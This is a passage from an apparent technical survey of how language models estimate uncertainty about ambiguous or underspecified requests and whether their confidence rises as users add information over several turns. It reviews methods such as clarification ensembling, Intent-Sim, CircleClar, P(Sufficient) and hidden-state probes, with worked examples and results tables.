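The models almost never pointed out that a question was ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions, Qwen 2.5 14B for 4, and the other three models for none. However, the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and give only the answer, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the same models would ask for clarification in an ordinary chat.

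In some models, adding the ambiguous questions only slightly lowered the PRR of verbalised confidence. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell from 0.57 to 0.53, while the PRR of mean token entropy fell from 0.57 to 0.42. The confidence a model states can apparently reflect ambiguity in a question even when its token probabilities do not.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard methods for measuring uncertainty fail under ambiguity. According to Goloburda and colleagues, the paper shows that the methods' performance can drop to near-random levels and gives a theoretical explanation. For instance, a model that splits its answers evenly between two equally likely readings has an entropy of 1 bit, so it looks less reliable than a model that always repeats one wrong answer.

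The content of the sampled answers may reveal more than their spread does. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) passed several answers from one model to a second model, which attributed the disagreement among them to an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge, or both. When knowledge was lacking, the second model also named the missing facts. Nan and colleagues report that this worked on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions, and on two multiple-choice sets, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro. But the method requires the answers to disagree. If the first model interprets an ambiguous question the same way each time and gives the same answer five times, its answers provide no evidence of the other readings.

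### Splitting the entropy

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a four-step method that brings out the other readings by changing the input.

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification says that the country is the US. If the request is already clear, the model returns it unchanged.
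2. The answering model receives the request together with one clarification and gives several answers, ten in their tests. It repeats this for each clarification.
3. A model groups answers with the same meaning, and the program pools the groups across all clarifications.
4. The program computes the entropy of the pool and splits it in two:

total entropy = mean entropy within clarifications + remainder

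The average variation in answers within each clarification remains even once the request is clear, and Hou and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the model's knowledge. They attribute the rest of the variation, which comes from differences between clarifications, to ambiguity in the request.

Suppose there are two clarifications and the model gives five answers to each.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z | Entropy |
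|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clarification | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Second clarification | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 bits |
| All ten answers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 bits |

The mean entropy within clarifications is (0.72 + 0) / 2 = 0.36 bits, leaving 1.36 − 0.36 = 1.00 bit. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the request, and the rest comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer under the first reading.

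The remainder is the mutual information between answer and clarification, or the number of bits an answer gives about which clarification produced it. In the example, no answer appears under both clarifications, so each answer identifies its clarification and the remainder is at its maximum of 1 bit. With n equally weighted clarifications, the maximum is log₂ n. For two clarifications, the remainder equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answer distributions.

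The same ten answers could have been split differently between the two clarifications. If the first had given X twice, Y once and Z twice, and the second X twice and Z three times, the total would still be 1.36 bits, but the mean within clarifications would be 1.25 bits and the remainder only 0.11. A score computed from the pooled answers alone cannot distinguish this case from the first. A remainder this small could be due to chance, because it can't be negative and small random differences between samples push it above zero.

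The clarifications correspond to the tasks in the sum by Kirchhof and colleagues. The split has the same form as the one for several trained models, but disagreement between answers now counts as aleatoric uncertainty, because the input varies and the model stays fixed.

Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguity in the request is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their term for missing knowledge departs from the usual definition. The assumption fails for a request to name one faction in the English Civil War. The request is clear, but a model that can name both factions can still give different answers under any single clarification. The method would attribute that variation to missing knowledge.

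### Tests of the split

Hou and colleagues tested whether the remainder could identify ambiguous inputs. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the answering model, with 200 questions from AmbigQA and 364 inputs from AmbigInst, their own set of 25 short tasks with clear or ambiguous instructions. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
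|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Model's stated probability that the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement between prompts with different examples | 0.54 | – |
| Remainder, clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | – |
| Remainder, clarifications from a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Remainder, clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The method in the third row imitates an ensemble of models by giving one model five different sets of worked examples. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both clear and ambiguous questions, so it did not help tell them apart.

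The method had some help on both datasets. For AmbigQA, GPT-4 saw the sixteen most similar questions as examples before it wrote its clarifications, and Llama had trained on the dataset's training questions. For AmbigInst, Hou and colleagues removed inputs for which every reading led to the same answer. The ambiguous inputs they kept should therefore have answers that differ between clarifications, and the remainder measures that difference. AmbigQA is probably the fairer test, since its questions come from real searches and some of its ambiguities only become apparent after reading several Wikipedia pages.

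The remainder is hard to interpret as an absolute number. With clarifications from GPT-4, it averaged 0.28 for clear questions and 0.67 for ambiguous ones. With clarifications from Llama, the averages were 0.55 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two GPT-4 averages, but both Llama averages are above it, so each source of clarifications needs its own threshold.

In another check, Hou and colleagues ran the method again on the clarified inputs. The remainder dropped sharply on both datasets, as expected if the clarifications had removed most of the ambiguity.

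They also used the total entropy of the pool to detect wrong answers, this time with paraphrases as the generated versions. Its AUROC was 0.72 on 200 Google search questions, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. On grade-school mathematics, total entropy scored 0.90 and semantic entropy 0.88. If answers differ between paraphrases, the remainder measures the model's sensitivity to wording, even though the request may have only one meaning.

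### Simulating the user's reply

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) measure uncertainty about what the user means without answering the request. Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model write one clarifying question and then ten replies as if it were the user. The score is the semantic entropy of these replies. In one of their examples, the user wants to translate "There, on the trunk," and the model asks what type of trunk it is. Three of five replies describe the back of a car and two describe a storage chest, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. Methods that track a whole conversation update a similar entropy over user goals after every turn.

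Intent-Sim doesn't use the answers, so it can't measure whether they depend on the interpretation chosen. Suppose a user asks when the first train to Bergen leaves without giving a day. If the first train leaves at the same time every day, replies naming seven different days could produce an entropy of up to 2.81 bits. The remainder from clarification ensembling would be 0, since all seven clarifications lead to the same answer.

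Zhang and Choi also have a different purpose, which is to predict which requests the model will answer better after a clarification. A request qualifies only if the model answers it wrongly at first and has the knowledge to answer correctly once the meaning is clear. They tested question answering on AmbigQA, inference between ambiguous sentences, and English-French translation. The table gives the AUROC for finding the requests whose answers improve.

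| Task and model | Likelihood of the answer | Entropy over sampled answers | Intent-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six rows, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in three of those four. Its average AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the entropy over sampled answers, at 0.55 compared with 0.54. With GPT-3 on questions, clarifying the 30% of inputs that either method ranked highest brought 49% of the improvement available from clarifying every input. These results are weak evidence for Intent-Sim, and because all three models are several years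 old, they don't show how well it would work with a current model.

The study also shows why an ambiguous request doesn't always need a clarifying question. When every reading of the AmbigQA questions counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 23% to 41%. When Zhang and Choi sampled readings to reflect what people probably meant, accuracy rose from 52% to 62%. Many requests have one dominant reading that the model already follows. A program that counts each clarification once treats rare and common readings alike. In the example with answers X, Y and Z, weighting the first clarification 0.9 and the second 0.1 would lower the remainder from 1.00 to 0.47 bits.

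### Degrees of similarity between answers

Clarification ensembling has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and many pairs fall in between. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), by Walha and colleagues, keeps the two-part split but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. A text encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a function called a kernel gives every pair of answers a similarity from 0 to 1. The program divides the resulting table by the number of answers and computes its eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and sum to 1. The von Neumann entropy of the answers is then

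VNE = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit if the answers are unrelated and 0 if they are identical, as with grouping. If the similarity is 0.8, the entropy is 0.47 bits, whereas grouping would give either 0 or 1. When similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the method gives the same results as ordinary entropy, so the worked example would still split into 0.36 and 1.00 bits.

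Walha and colleagues report that their estimates outperform baselines on standard benchmarks. They also point out how much computation the method needs, since generating m answers for each of n clarifications takes n × m answers per request.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) applied this entropy to open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the remainder detected labelled ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63, lower than the 0.72 that Hou and colleagues obtained on AmbigQA. Part of the gap may come from the source of the clarifications. Each model wrote five itself and gave ten answers to each, whereas Hou and colleagues had GPT-4 write theirs with similar questions as examples.

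Azizi also tested whether the other part of the split, the mean within clarifications, was better than total entropy at finding questions for which none of the fifty answers was correct. It was better in 15 of 17 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain in AUROC was only 0.012, so the split added very little for finding likely errors.

### Readings the model can answer

Hou and colleagues' program drops a clarification if all ten answers to it are refusals, so a valid reading can disappear because the model doesn't know the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence on the model explicit by defining world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question admits, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give.

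One example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so the world ambiguity is 2. The model ambiguity is 1 for a model that knows only the 2016 cast.

Tang and colleagues also define a valid clarification as one that has exactly one answer, which must be among the correct answers to the original question. A question about who voiced Mowgli in 1967 is clear but fails the second condition. Clarifications with the same answer count as one, so each correct answer corresponds to one class of clarifications, provided that some clarification can single it out.

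Their method, CircleClar, uses this correspondence to check candidate answers. The model lists all plausible answers to the question several times. For each candidate, it writes a clarification under which that candidate would be correct, then answers the clarified question several times. The program keeps a candidate if it is the most frequent answer and its share of the answers reaches a set threshold. For example, if the model proposes Sterling Holloway, writes a question about the 1967 film and repeatedly answers "Holloway", the program keeps him as a candidate. The number of candidates kept is the estimate of model ambiguity.

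Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, another 100 that were annotated more carefully, and 96 ambiguous database requests. They adapted clarification ensembling to return a set of answers and scored each set by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned. CircleClar scored best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the carefully annotated questions, its F1 with GPT-5.4-mini was 74%, compared with 64% for clarification ensembling. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69% and clarification ensembling 78%. The adapted version of clarification ensembling had an advantage in these comparisons because Tang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 for each model and dataset.

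They then tested how well different scores detect whether a model can give at least two correct answers. CircleClar did best overall, and most others, including clarification ensembling and Intent-Sim, were close to chance. This is consistent with the earlier results because all 1,000 AmbigQA questions were ambiguous in the ordinary sense, so the test separated questions with two or more known answers from questions with one or none. The reference labels also resemble CircleClar's own check, since Tang and colleagues counted an answer as known if the model reliably returned to it when given the dataset's clarification.

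Tang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding what to do next: abstain if the model has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask if it has several. CircleClar followed this rule better overall than models instructed to follow it. The rule can still fail a user. If the model knows only the 1967 cast and the user means the 2016 film, the model answers "Sterling Holloway" without mentioning that there are two films. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. A user would benefit from hearing about those too.

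A model that recognises an ambiguity may not ask about it. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Su and Cardie in which models often identified ambiguous inputs when asked directly, but answered them without comment in ordinary use.

### When the clarifications miss the user's reading

A score based on clarifications covers only the readings that the model writes down. Azizi gives the example "What is the capital of South Africa?" Pretoria is the executive capital, Cape Town the legislative capital and Bloemfontein the judicial capital. Suppose a model always answers each clarified question correctly. With all three clarifications, the remainder is 1.58 bits. If the judicial clarification is missing, the remainder is 1 bit. The score still shows that the question is ambiguous, but a user who wants the judicial capital won't find it among the answers. If the model writes only the executive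 clarification, the remainder is 0 and the question appears clear.

A faulty clarification can also raise the score. If a clarification changes the question, for instance to the largest city in South Africa, the answers differ for a reason unrelated to the user's request. Hou and colleagues tested monotonicity by clarifying the inputs a second time, but that test would not catch this error because a changed question can still be clear.

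On AmbigQA, replacing GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90, while the answering model stayed the same. Better clarifications could therefore remove much of the error. The score of 0.90 is an upper limit, however, because the annotators had found the possible answers before they wrote the clarifications.

Azizi measured how often the reference answer appeared anywhere among the fifty sampled answers. On 60 held-out AmbigQA questions, it appeared for 67% with Qwen3-8B, 73% with Ministral 3 8B and 63% with Gemma 4 E4B. For the rest, no weighting or ranking of the samples could have recovered the reference answer. An answer can be absent because no clarification covered the right reading, the model lacked the fact, or the matching rule was too strict, and these figures don't separate those causes. Across all six of Azizi's datasets, the share rose from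 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with the larger Qwen3-32B.

In a conversation, the user can make up for some of these omissions. Hou and colleagues suggest showing the generated clarifications when the remainder is high and letting the user choose. In their tests, the answers covered the target reading more often as the number of clarifications increased, but a long list is tedious to read. The user should also be able to reply in their own words, in case none of the options fits. An open question such as "Which capital do you mean?" already allows this.

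A remainder near zero is more of a problem, because it gives the system no reason to ask for clarification. A high remainder is stronger evidence that a request is ambiguous than a low one is that it is clear, at least if the clarifications are faithful to the request.

### A conversation history as the input

None of these tests used a conversation history as input. Hou and colleagues used single questions and instructions, and Tang and colleagues used single questions and database requests. Zhang and Choi simulated one exchange after a single request, and they list conversations of arbitrary length as a problem they did not address. Their translation data originally included a preceding sentence that clarified the next one, but they removed it to make the test sentences ambiguous. Azizi did not evaluate multi-turn settings in which a model acts as an agent.

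The formula places no limit on the input, so one can replace the question with the whole history, write clarifications of the latest message, and compute the same two terms. The accuracy of the result would depend on how well the model uses the history when it writes the clarifications. One of Hou and colleagues' example questions is what the lowest number on the FM dial is, and the answer depends on the country. If the user mentioned four turns earlier that they live in Norway, the model should write only one clarification. A model that overlooks the remark would write several and make a clear request look ambiguous.

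The amount of computation also grows with each turn. At fifty answers per turn, a ten-turn conversation requires 500 sampled answers, each of which must take the whole history into account. A system could reduce this by running a faster check first, but the usual uncertainty scores are a poor choice for that check because they can be low on requests that need clarification.

A history can also contain a conflict. In the Tuesday and Thursday example, a model would probably write one clarification for each day. If it then answered with the day in each clarification, the remainder would be 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the user had never named a day and the model had written the same two clarifications. The entropy doesn't show that, after a conflict, each clarification overrules something the user said.

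## Whether confidence rises as information arrives

Users often supply missing details over several turns. A good confidence score should start low and rise as those details arrive. Researchers have tested this by giving a model clues one at a time and tracking its confidence. They have also trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether the user has given enough information. Nearly all of these tests use conversations in which everything the user says is true, so they cover missing information but not conflicting information.

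### Calibration and rising confidence

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for conversations in which each turn adds a clue. Confidence should match accuracy at every stage, and it should rise from one turn to the next.

Conversations differ in length, so Zhang and colleagues place turns on a common scale. Turn i of a conversation with L turns has the information level i/L. The third turn of four is at 0.75, and the third turn of eight is at 0.375. They sort turns by level into B bins and compute

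InfoECE = (1/B) Σ |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b is the share of correct answers in bin b and conf_b is the average confidence there. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.90 in early turns, when 10% of its answers are correct, and 0.95 in late turns, when 55% are correct. The gaps are 0.80 and 0.40, so the InfoECE is 0.60.

Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence instead, which makes it stricter in one respect. If half the answers at one information level are correct, and the model gives the correct ones a confidence of 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. InfoECE is then zero, while ECE is 0.9. The information level is also only a share of the turns, so a clue that settles the answer counts the same as one that rules out almost nothing.

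For the second requirement, Zhang and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

Four turns with confidences 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs. Confidence rises in five of them and falls only between the second and third turns, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1, when confidence falls at every turn, to 1, when it rises at every turn. Ties add nothing to the numerator but still count as pairs, so 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give 5/6, or 0.83. The size of a change doesn't affect τ. Confidences of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give a τ of 1 even if all four answers are wrong, which is why the study also needs InfoECE.

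### Asking whether the clues leave one answer

P(True) is measured by asking a model whether its answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues propose a related score, P(Sufficient), which is measured by asking the model whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly this one. The model must reply A for yes or B for no, and the score is the probability of A.

The two scores should differ when the model makes a lucky guess. In one of the study's conversations, the clues so far describe an inland, tropical city in Southeast Asia. The right answer is Bogor, in Indonesia. A model that guesses Bogor is correct, but P(Sufficient) should still be low because other cities fit the same clues.

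This aim conflicts somewhat with the calibration requirement. If two equally likely cities remain, a guess is right half the time, so a calibrated confidence would be 0.5. A perfect judgment of sufficiency would be 0, because the clues do not single out either city. In a four-turn conversation where only the last clue settles the answer, that judgment would give scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a modest τ of 0.5. Calibration and τ therefore both favour a score that climbs gradually over one that is exactly right about sufficiency.

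Option B covers information that is insufficient, allows alternative answers or contradicts the answer, so a low P(Sufficient) does not distinguish a conflict from the other two cases.

### Conversations built from clues

Zhang and colleagues generated conversations from two guessing games. In 20Q, the clues are answers to yes-or-no questions about a hidden thing, such as a television. In GUESS, they are answers to open questions about a hidden city. Two language models playing freely can waste turns on irrelevant or misleading questions, so the study gives them fixed roles. The Hinter is given the answer and provides a helpful clue each turn. The Guesser then names its best guess and states whether other answers are still plausible. The game ends when the Guesser is right and states that no other answer is plausible. Zhang and colleagues discarded games that never ended this way.

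The resulting data contain 1,848 turns about 226 entities for 20Q and 1,625 turns about 223 cities for GUESS. The tested models read a fixed history up to a given turn, without choosing any of the questions, and then make a guess. Each guess receives a confidence score.

Two existing sets of quiz questions, GRACE and TrickMe, serve as a comparison to the guessing games. Their clues start obscure and become easier, but each question has only one answer from the beginning. One GRACE question opens with a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends by asking for the surname of the saxophonist behind *Giant Steps*. A model that can't answer after the first clue lacks knowledge, whereas in the guessing games several answers still fit the history.

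The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, all open-weight models from 2024. It compared P(Sufficient) with P(True), self-consistency over repeated answers, and verbalised confidence, which the models stated directly or after reasoning step by step.

### How well the scores met the requirements

The table shows results for the two larger models on GUESS, with both measures multiplied by 100. Lower InfoECE and higher τ are better.

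| Score | Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE | Llama 3.1 70B, τ | Qwen2.5 72B, InfoECE | Qwen2.5 72B, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, direct | 65.52 | 16.92 | 67.04 | 52.81 |
| Verbalised, after reasoning | 70.16 | 18.24 | 64.63 | 79.00 |
| Self-consistency | 56.88 | 2.59 | 68.93 | 12.52 |
| P(True) | 79.97 | 3.29 | 57.56 | 54.87 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.27 | 81.51 | 28.32 | 83.76 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 5.27, compared with 79.97 for P(True). The model's guesses were right 19% of the time on average, so P(True) must have been above 0.9 for most of them.

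The low accuracy also makes it easy for a score to look calibrated on GUESS. A score that was always 0 would have an InfoECE roughly equal to the model's accuracy, since that would be the gap at every level. For Llama 3.1 70B this is about 19, and P(Sufficient) does clearly better. For the other three models, the InfoECE of P(Sufficient) on GUESS was between 27 and 35, while a constant 0 would have scored between 13 and 16. The constant would also have had a lower InfoECE for those three models on 20Q, although it would be useless in practice and its τ would be 0. The figure of 5.27 is therefore the best case for P(Sufficient), and the more consistent evidence in its favour is that it rises with the clues.

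P(Sufficient) mostly lost its advantage on the quiz questions. Self-consistency had the lowest InfoECE in four of the eight combinations of model and quiz set, P(Sufficient) in three and P(True) in one. This makes sense if P(Sufficient) mainly measures how many answers remain possible, because a quiz question has only one possible answer from the start.

A model usually changes its guess during a game, so the τ values in the table compare confidence in different cities. Zhang and colleagues also computed τ for the model's confidence in the correct answer at every turn. For Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, this raised τ from 3.29 to 26.01 for P(True) and from 81.51 to 86.55 for P(Sufficient). Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can partly recognise when the clues fit the right answer, but the same model's τ for direct verbalised confidence fell from 16.92 to −11.16. A deployed system could not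 use this version of τ because it doesn't know the correct answer.

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, ran a similar test on 583 medical cases. They gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of a patient's information in six steps and asked for a diagnosis at each step. Accuracy rose almost linearly. Directly verbalised confidence followed accuracy closely, with correlations across the three datasets of 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama 3.1 and 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The correlations for P(True), which they tested only on Llama 3.1, ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, and none was statistically significant.

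Both studies found that P(True) did not reliably track the arrival of information, at least in Llama models. Their results for verbalised confidence are also compatible, because a correlation only tests whether two quantities rise together. Verbalised confidence can rise steadily while remaining far too high, as it did for Qwen2.5 72B. Each of Ren and colleagues' correlations also uses only six data points.

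### Real clues and empty exchanges

Confidence could rise simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a placebo, an exchange that adds a turn but no useful information. On GUESS, the placebo might be "Does the city contain buildings?" with the answer "Yes". They compared confidence before the clue, after the placebo and after the real clue. The table gives the averages on GUESS, again multiplied by 100.

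| Model | Score | Before | After placebo | After real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(Sufficient) | 44.18 | 45.88 | 54.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(Sufficient) | 14.27 | 2.97 | 27.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | P(Sufficient) | 41.38 | 20.04 | 45.77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(Sufficient) | 64.96 | 53.16 | 51.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 73.63 | 85.38 | 83.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(True) | 88.16 | 88.14 | 95.17 |
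| Qwen2.5 7B | P(True) | 39.69 | 35.91 | 50.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(True) | 51.98 | 66.59 | 81.25 |

P(True) partly depends on the length of the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, an empty exchange raised it slightly more than a real clue did. P(Sufficient) usually distinguishes a real clue from an empty exchange. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 14.27 to 2.97 after an empty exchange and rose to 27.58 after a real clue. Across both games and all four models, P(Sufficient) rose after a real clue in seven of eight cases.

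The exception is Qwen2.5 72B on GUESS, where P(Sufficient) fell after both a real clue and the placebo, an empty exchange. The clue lowered it from 64.96 to 51.98. Zhang and colleagues do not mark this fall as statistically significant, although they do mark the slightly smaller fall after the placebo. Over whole conversations, the same model had the highest τ in the table of GUESS results, so the fall after a clue can't be typical.

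Zhang and colleagues interpret the falls after placebos as a strength, since P(Sufficient) "penalizes" uninformative turns. But an uninformative exchange neither rules out a city nor makes one possible again, so a score that measured the accumulated evidence would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote, when describing the design, that a placebo should cause a negligible change. A fall from 14.27 to 2.97 suggests that the score gives too much weight to the latest exchange. In an ordinary chat, where users also say "thanks" or make a joke, such a score might lead the model to ask a clarifying question that the user has already answered.

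Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that Qwen2.5 7B's verbalised confidence instead fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed flat.

### The same clues in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues also summarized the clues in a sentence or two and gave the model the summary as a single prompt. Accuracy hardly changed, even though earlier research had found that models often do worse when a task arrives over several turns. For Llama 3.1 70B on 20Q, accuracy went from 33.87% to 32.31%, but P(Sufficient) fell from 34.80 to 15.30. For Qwen2.5 7B, P(Sufficient) fell from 63.13 to 13.23.

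A summary that keeps all the clues leaves the same answers open as the conversation did, so sufficiency should not change. It did change, and by more than self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency score relies partly on the question-and-answer format. Some chat systems summarise long histories to save space, and a threshold chosen on full conversations would no longer suit those summaries.

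The study's appendix reports that summaries made P(Sufficient) better calibrated in larger models and worse in smaller ones. But the figures for the two Llama models appear to be swapped. The appendix lists the 70B model's InfoECE without a summary as 40.29 on 20Q and 34.70 on GUESS, close to the 8B model's 41.08 and 35.17 in the main results. If the figures are swapped, summaries improved the 8B model's InfoECE on 20Q from 40.29 to 9.81 and worsened the 70B model's from 6.99 to 24.57. The effect then depends on the original score rather than model size, because a summary lowers P(Sufficient), which helps when the score was too high and hurts when it was about right.

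### When confidence should fall

Requiring confidence to rise is reasonable for the guessing games, where the Hinter's clues are meant to be true and useful, but confidence should not rise at every turn. Suppose a hidden town is Bergen with probability 0.6 and Hamar or Lillehammer with probability 0.2 each. If the next clue is that the town is inland, Bergen is ruled out and the other two towns have probability 0.5 each, so confidence in the best guess correctly falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the clue is that the town is on the coast, confidence rises to 1. Weighted by the probability of each clue, average confidence rises to 0.8.

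A model that updates its probabilities correctly can become less confident in its best guess after a clue arrives, even though its expected confidence never falls. In contrast, once a set of clues singles out one answer, further clues can't change that, as long as every clue is true and only rules answers out. The requirement that confidence rise as information arrives therefore suits P(Sufficient) better than it suits scores for whether a guess is correct.

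The requirement does not hold when a user's statements conflict. In the example of the meeting on Tuesday or Thursday, confidence in the best answer should be 0.5 at first, 0.9 after the user says "Tuesday", and 0.5 again after they say "Thursday", which gives a τ of 0. A model that overlooked the conflict and went from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.95 would get a perfect τ of 1. A high τ could therefore be a sign of failure on conversations that contain conflicts. Zhang and colleagues included no such conversations and chose placebos that do not contradict the history. They note that their data leave out corrections and changes of topic, among other things.

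False information can leave confidence high as well. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models documents before they answered biomedical questions. A correct document raised average accuracy from 0.82 to 0.92, with an ECE of 0.06. An incorrect document lowered accuracy to 0.43 and raised ECE to 0.46, so confidence must have stayed near 0.9 while most answers were wrong. When the models received both documents, ECE was 0.08 in one order and 0.17 in the other. This shows that the order of conflicting statements can affect calibration, but it is only indirect evidence about conversations because the documents came in a single prompt.

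Confidence can rise too early even when the new information is true. Tran's *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that when a question requires several facts, confirming one of them can increase the rate of confident wrong answers, and that the rate falls again once the evidence is complete. A user who disputes a correct answer adds a turn but no evidence. To assess such conversations, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring ECE separately at each turn.

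A method can make confidence respond to contradictions by checking for them explicitly. MedConf, which Ren and colleagues propose for diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about the disease the model has named and lists the expected symptoms and their importance. The model then labels each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, based on the patient's statements, and combines the labels into a score from 0 to 100. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. Fever supports the diagnosis, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30.

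On one dataset with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 existing methods in the study. That average includes some weak methods, so the lead over the best of them is smaller. MedConf checks a patient's statements against a diagnosis but not against each other. It does keep separate labels for missing and contradictory evidence until the last step, so a system could show those labels alongside the score.

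### Reading missing information from hidden states

The scores above all depend on what a model writes or on its probabilities for the next token. A model also computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and training one does not change the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* trained probes on the hidden states of six open-weight models from late 2025 and 2026 to predict whether the information given is enough to answer a question.

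On single questions, the probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, with an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 within a dataset. They also worked on other datasets with the same type of question. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between sets of math problems with missing quantities, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about a passage that lacks the answer. Results were much less stable when a probe was trained on one of these types and tested on the other, or tested on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans invented or discovered mathematics.

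The study then used its 423 conversations, which contain 1,661 labelled turn-states. A turn-state is the conversation up to and including a user message, before the model replies. The tasks are to solve grade-school math problems, write short Python functions, and write sentences from a data record. In 21% of the conversations, the user gives every necessary detail before the last turn.

Probes trained on single questions did not generalize to these conversations. The study tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In three of them, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where the probes had been most accurate on single questions. Values below 0.5 mean that a probe tended to rate complete requests as less complete than unfinished ones. Probes on the first one or two layers did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, but partly by picking up surface features of the text.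 In 74 to 98% of conversations, the probes classified the request as complete too early, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns, so a system relying on them would stop asking questions too soon.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.93. Using only a turn's position in its conversation gives the same result, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. The study therefore also compared turns at the same position, such as all third turns. The probes' AUROC in this comparison was 0.79 to 0.81, averaged over turns two to four.

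A bag-of-words classifier reached 0.79 in the same comparison. It uses only the words in the user's messages, ignoring their order and giving more weight to rarer ones. The hidden states contain information about whether a request is complete, but the study gives no evidence that the probes extract more than the words provide. The simpler classifier also works with commercial models that do not expose their hidden states. But both methods need labelled conversations of a similar kind, and all the conversations here came from three types of generated task.

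### Why better detection did not reliably improve answers

*Knowing When Not to Answer* also used the probes to decide when a model should ask for more information. If the probe estimated at least a 0.5 probability that a request was underspecified, a prompt told the model to ask one clarifying question. If a task detail that had not yet come up answered the question, a simulated user replied with that detail. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

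| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Questions at random turns | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Questions when the probe indicates | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
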